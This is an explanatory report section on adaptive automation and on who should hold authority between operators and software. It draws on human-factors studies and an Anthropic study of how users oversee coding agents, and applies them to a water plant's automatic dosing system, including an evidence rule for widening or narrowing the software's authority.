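| Model | Predicted workload | Can act in advance | Fails for people who don't fit the model |

Automated help can work better when it is timed to a person's workload. In one experiment that O'Hara and Higgins review, students had to keep a moving target centred and got help when their brain activity indicated high workload. They did better than students who got help on the same schedule regardless of their own workload. Other results are mixed, and most come from students working on simplified simulations.

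A trigger with a single threshold can also make control switch rapidly between the person and the system. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task switched between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. O'Hara and Higgins found no research that establishes a minimum time between changes. They suggest adapting the methods used for "chattering" alarms, which turn on and off as a reading wavers around its limit.

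At the plant, the calculated dose in a storm might vary between 98% and 102% of the maximum, while a handover takes at least an hour. The software should therefore hand over dosing at 100% but offer to take it back only after the calculated dose has stayed below 90% for an hour.

### Brief returns to manual work

Changing the allocation can also keep people attentive. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had volunteers fly a simulator for three half-hour sessions. As in the complacency experiments, the volunteers did two tasks by hand while software monitored the gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did so. The control groups left the gauges to the software throughout.

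Everyone was poor at catching the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups caught significantly more of them than before. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. This was the only study the review found that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people notice failures.

The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it can't show whether the plant's weekly hour of manual control keeps operators alert for a week. Splitting the hour into six ten-minute periods would match the experiment more closely, but a new dose at the plant takes half an hour to show in the reading, so an operator would hand back control before seeing the result.

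Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied the level of automation and when it was on. Students eliminated moving targets on a screen while monitoring a second display. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the level had most effect on main-task performance, which was best at low levels, and on awareness, which was best at intermediate levels. Alternating between manual and automatic work mainly affected workload and performance on the second task. The plant can therefore choose the level of automation and the schedule of manual work for different reasons. The schedule was fixed in advance, though, so the experiment did not test a system that responds to its operator.

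### Adjusting to a learned model or to better information

Two recent methods aim to improve the timing of changes in allocation. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) start with a detailed computer simulation of a driver following another car. An algorithm presents the simulated driver with different gaps, records the responses and condenses them into a small model with 13 states. A second program then searches for a strategy that avoids a collision whatever the modelled driver does. The resulting strategy can leave the driver alone, give a hint or brake. The guarantee against collisions holds only as far as the small model matches the driver. The researchers have not yet used the method's loop for correcting the model, and no real person has driven with the strategy.

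Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026), in *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, give authority to whichever party has the better information. In their simulation, a central system sends two driverless vehicles to a transfer point that its record wrongly lists as ready. With fixed authority, both vehicles commit and get stuck. With the new scheme, the first vehicle gains authority as it approaches, its sensors correct the central record, and the central system holds the second vehicle back. The simulation covers only one scenario, with thresholds set by hand, and authority moves between two pieces of software, not between software and a person.

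The principle still suits the plant. The software should lose its authority over the dose when its information is poor, such as when the two analysers differ by more than 0.1, because the operator can test the water and then has better information. If the operator can't test the water, the outlet valve should close.

### Who should have the last word

People generally prefer to choose the level of automation themselves, and some evidence suggests they perform better when they do. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment in which people supervised several unmanned vehicles. Those who chose the level of automation performed better and felt more confident than those whose level changed with their performance, though they had more work to do.

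Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on simultaneous cockpit-like tasks. A model of workload determined when automation should take over a task. In some sessions the automation then took over automatically, and in others the aviator chose whether it did. When aviators chose, they understood the situation better after the change and relied on the automation more appropriately. A display explaining what the automation was doing and why raised their workload. The students who chose between unmanned vehicles had found such information helpful, perhaps because they didn't have four tasks competing for their attention, as the aviators did. An explanation that people can open when they want one might suit both groups.

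However, choosing takes time and attention, and people may have little of either when they most need help. Inagaki cites experiments in which automation that people had to switch on themselves helped them less when workload rose suddenly, and people used it less when they were tired.

He modelled an engine failure during take-off and proved, by comparing expected losses, that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have authority if the aircraft is far below the critical speed, above which it can no longer stop safely on the runway. The computer should have it if the aircraft has almost reached that speed and the pilot may hesitate. In between, the choice depends on the circumstances.

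Suppose, for example, that 90% of alerts are true, and that a pilot recognises every false alert but hesitates over 5% of the true ones. The computer stops on every alert.

| | Far below the critical speed | Almost at the critical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless stop | 10 | 50 |
| Cost of a late stop | 5 | 500 |
| Computer's expected loss (0.1 × needless stop) | 1 | 5 |
| Pilot's expected loss (0.9 × 0.05 × late stop) | 0.2 | 22.5 |

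The pilot's better judgement matters more than the computer's speed only while there is plenty of runway left, because hesitating does little harm then but is disastrous when there is almost none.

A better display does not always remove the need to give the computer authority. Inagaki found that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display told them "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". In later experiments, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority with the computer did.

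The argument depends on time being short, so it supports an outlet valve that closes if nobody responds. It doesn't justify giving the plant's software final authority over doses, because the operator has hours to decide those. O'Hara and Higgins also report a suggestion by Inagaki and Sheridan that people more readily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. Operators may therefore resent the ceiling on the pump more than the valve, and the engineers should explain the ceiling to them before the first storm.

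### How allocation shifts with experience

People also change an allocation gradually as they get used to a machine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this in Claude Code by measuring the share of sessions in which the user let the agent carry out every action without asking, and the share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) in which the user interrupted.

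| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action (consent) to watching and intervening (veto). The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest worry, that people who stop approving each action also stop watching.

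The study doesn't establish that experienced users interrupt at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure how many harmful actions users caught or missed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so some of the difference may come from who they are rather than what they learned.

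Anthropic was studying its own product, used another of its models to classify much of the data, and has a commercial interest in users granting more autonomy. It acknowledges that the default settings, which then required approval for each action, may explain part of the shift. It also cautions that software is unusually easy to check, so the pattern may not carry over to other work. The automatic check is now the default for most subscribers, so new users no longer start with the same default settings.

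On Anthropic's wider service for developers, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex ones. Approving every step is less practical in long tasks, so people can end up giving agents more authority because checking has become tiresome, without evidence that the agents can be trusted with it.

### A rule for widening or narrowing authority

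An organisation can guard against this by agreeing the evidence in advance:

1. Write down the proposed change, the conditions it covers and the highest failure rate that would be acceptable.
2. Collect 3 ÷ that rate independent trials without a failure, in those conditions, with a check that would have revealed one.
3. Widen the machine's authority by one step, for one function.
4. Narrow it at once after a serious failure, or when the software, the sensors or the conditions change.
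5. After a failure, restart the count only if somebody has found and fixed the cause. Otherwise, keep the failure in the count and collect more trials.

The fifth step prevents organisations from misleading themselves by repeating a test until the machine passes. A machine that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 tests in a row. If the organisation restarts the count after every failure and stops at the first 60 passes in a row, the machine will eventually pass.

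Widening the automatic dose range needs more evidence than narrowing it, because widening it too soon could send bad water to a town, while narrowing it unnecessarily wastes some staff time. Any operator can therefore switch the pump to manual, but only the plant manager, who is responsible for the range, can widen it.

The same arithmetic works for time. Eleven months without a failure put the software's failure rate below 3 ÷ 0.92, or about 3.3 a year.

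| Proposed change at the plant | Evidence needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Keep software dosing within the range, with the valve and the weekly manual hour | Fewer than 5 failures a year | Keep it, since the record supports fewer than 3.3 |
| Drop the weekly manual hour | Fewer than 2.5 failures a year, or about 14 clean months | Not yet, and only if operators' recovery stays within four hours |
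| Let the software exceed its maximum without the manager | 60 sound requests, to show that fewer than 5% are wrong | No, since five requests a year would take 12 years |
| Install a new version of the software | A new record, including storms | Allow it a narrower range of doses at first |

Months without a recorded failure are evidence that the new version works only if somebody would have noticed a failure, which is another reason to keep the hand test in every shift. They are also evidence only for the weather that occurred in them. If the new version is installed in a dry June, two months without a failure are not evidence that it can handle storms, so the narrower range should stay until the software has run through several storms with an operator watching.

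The plant should also narrow the software's authority when the operators get worse. If recovery in the weekly sessions takes longer than the two hours in the plant's calculation, each software failure will do more harm, even if the software is as good as ever. The manager should then schedule more manual hours until recovery takes less than two hours again.
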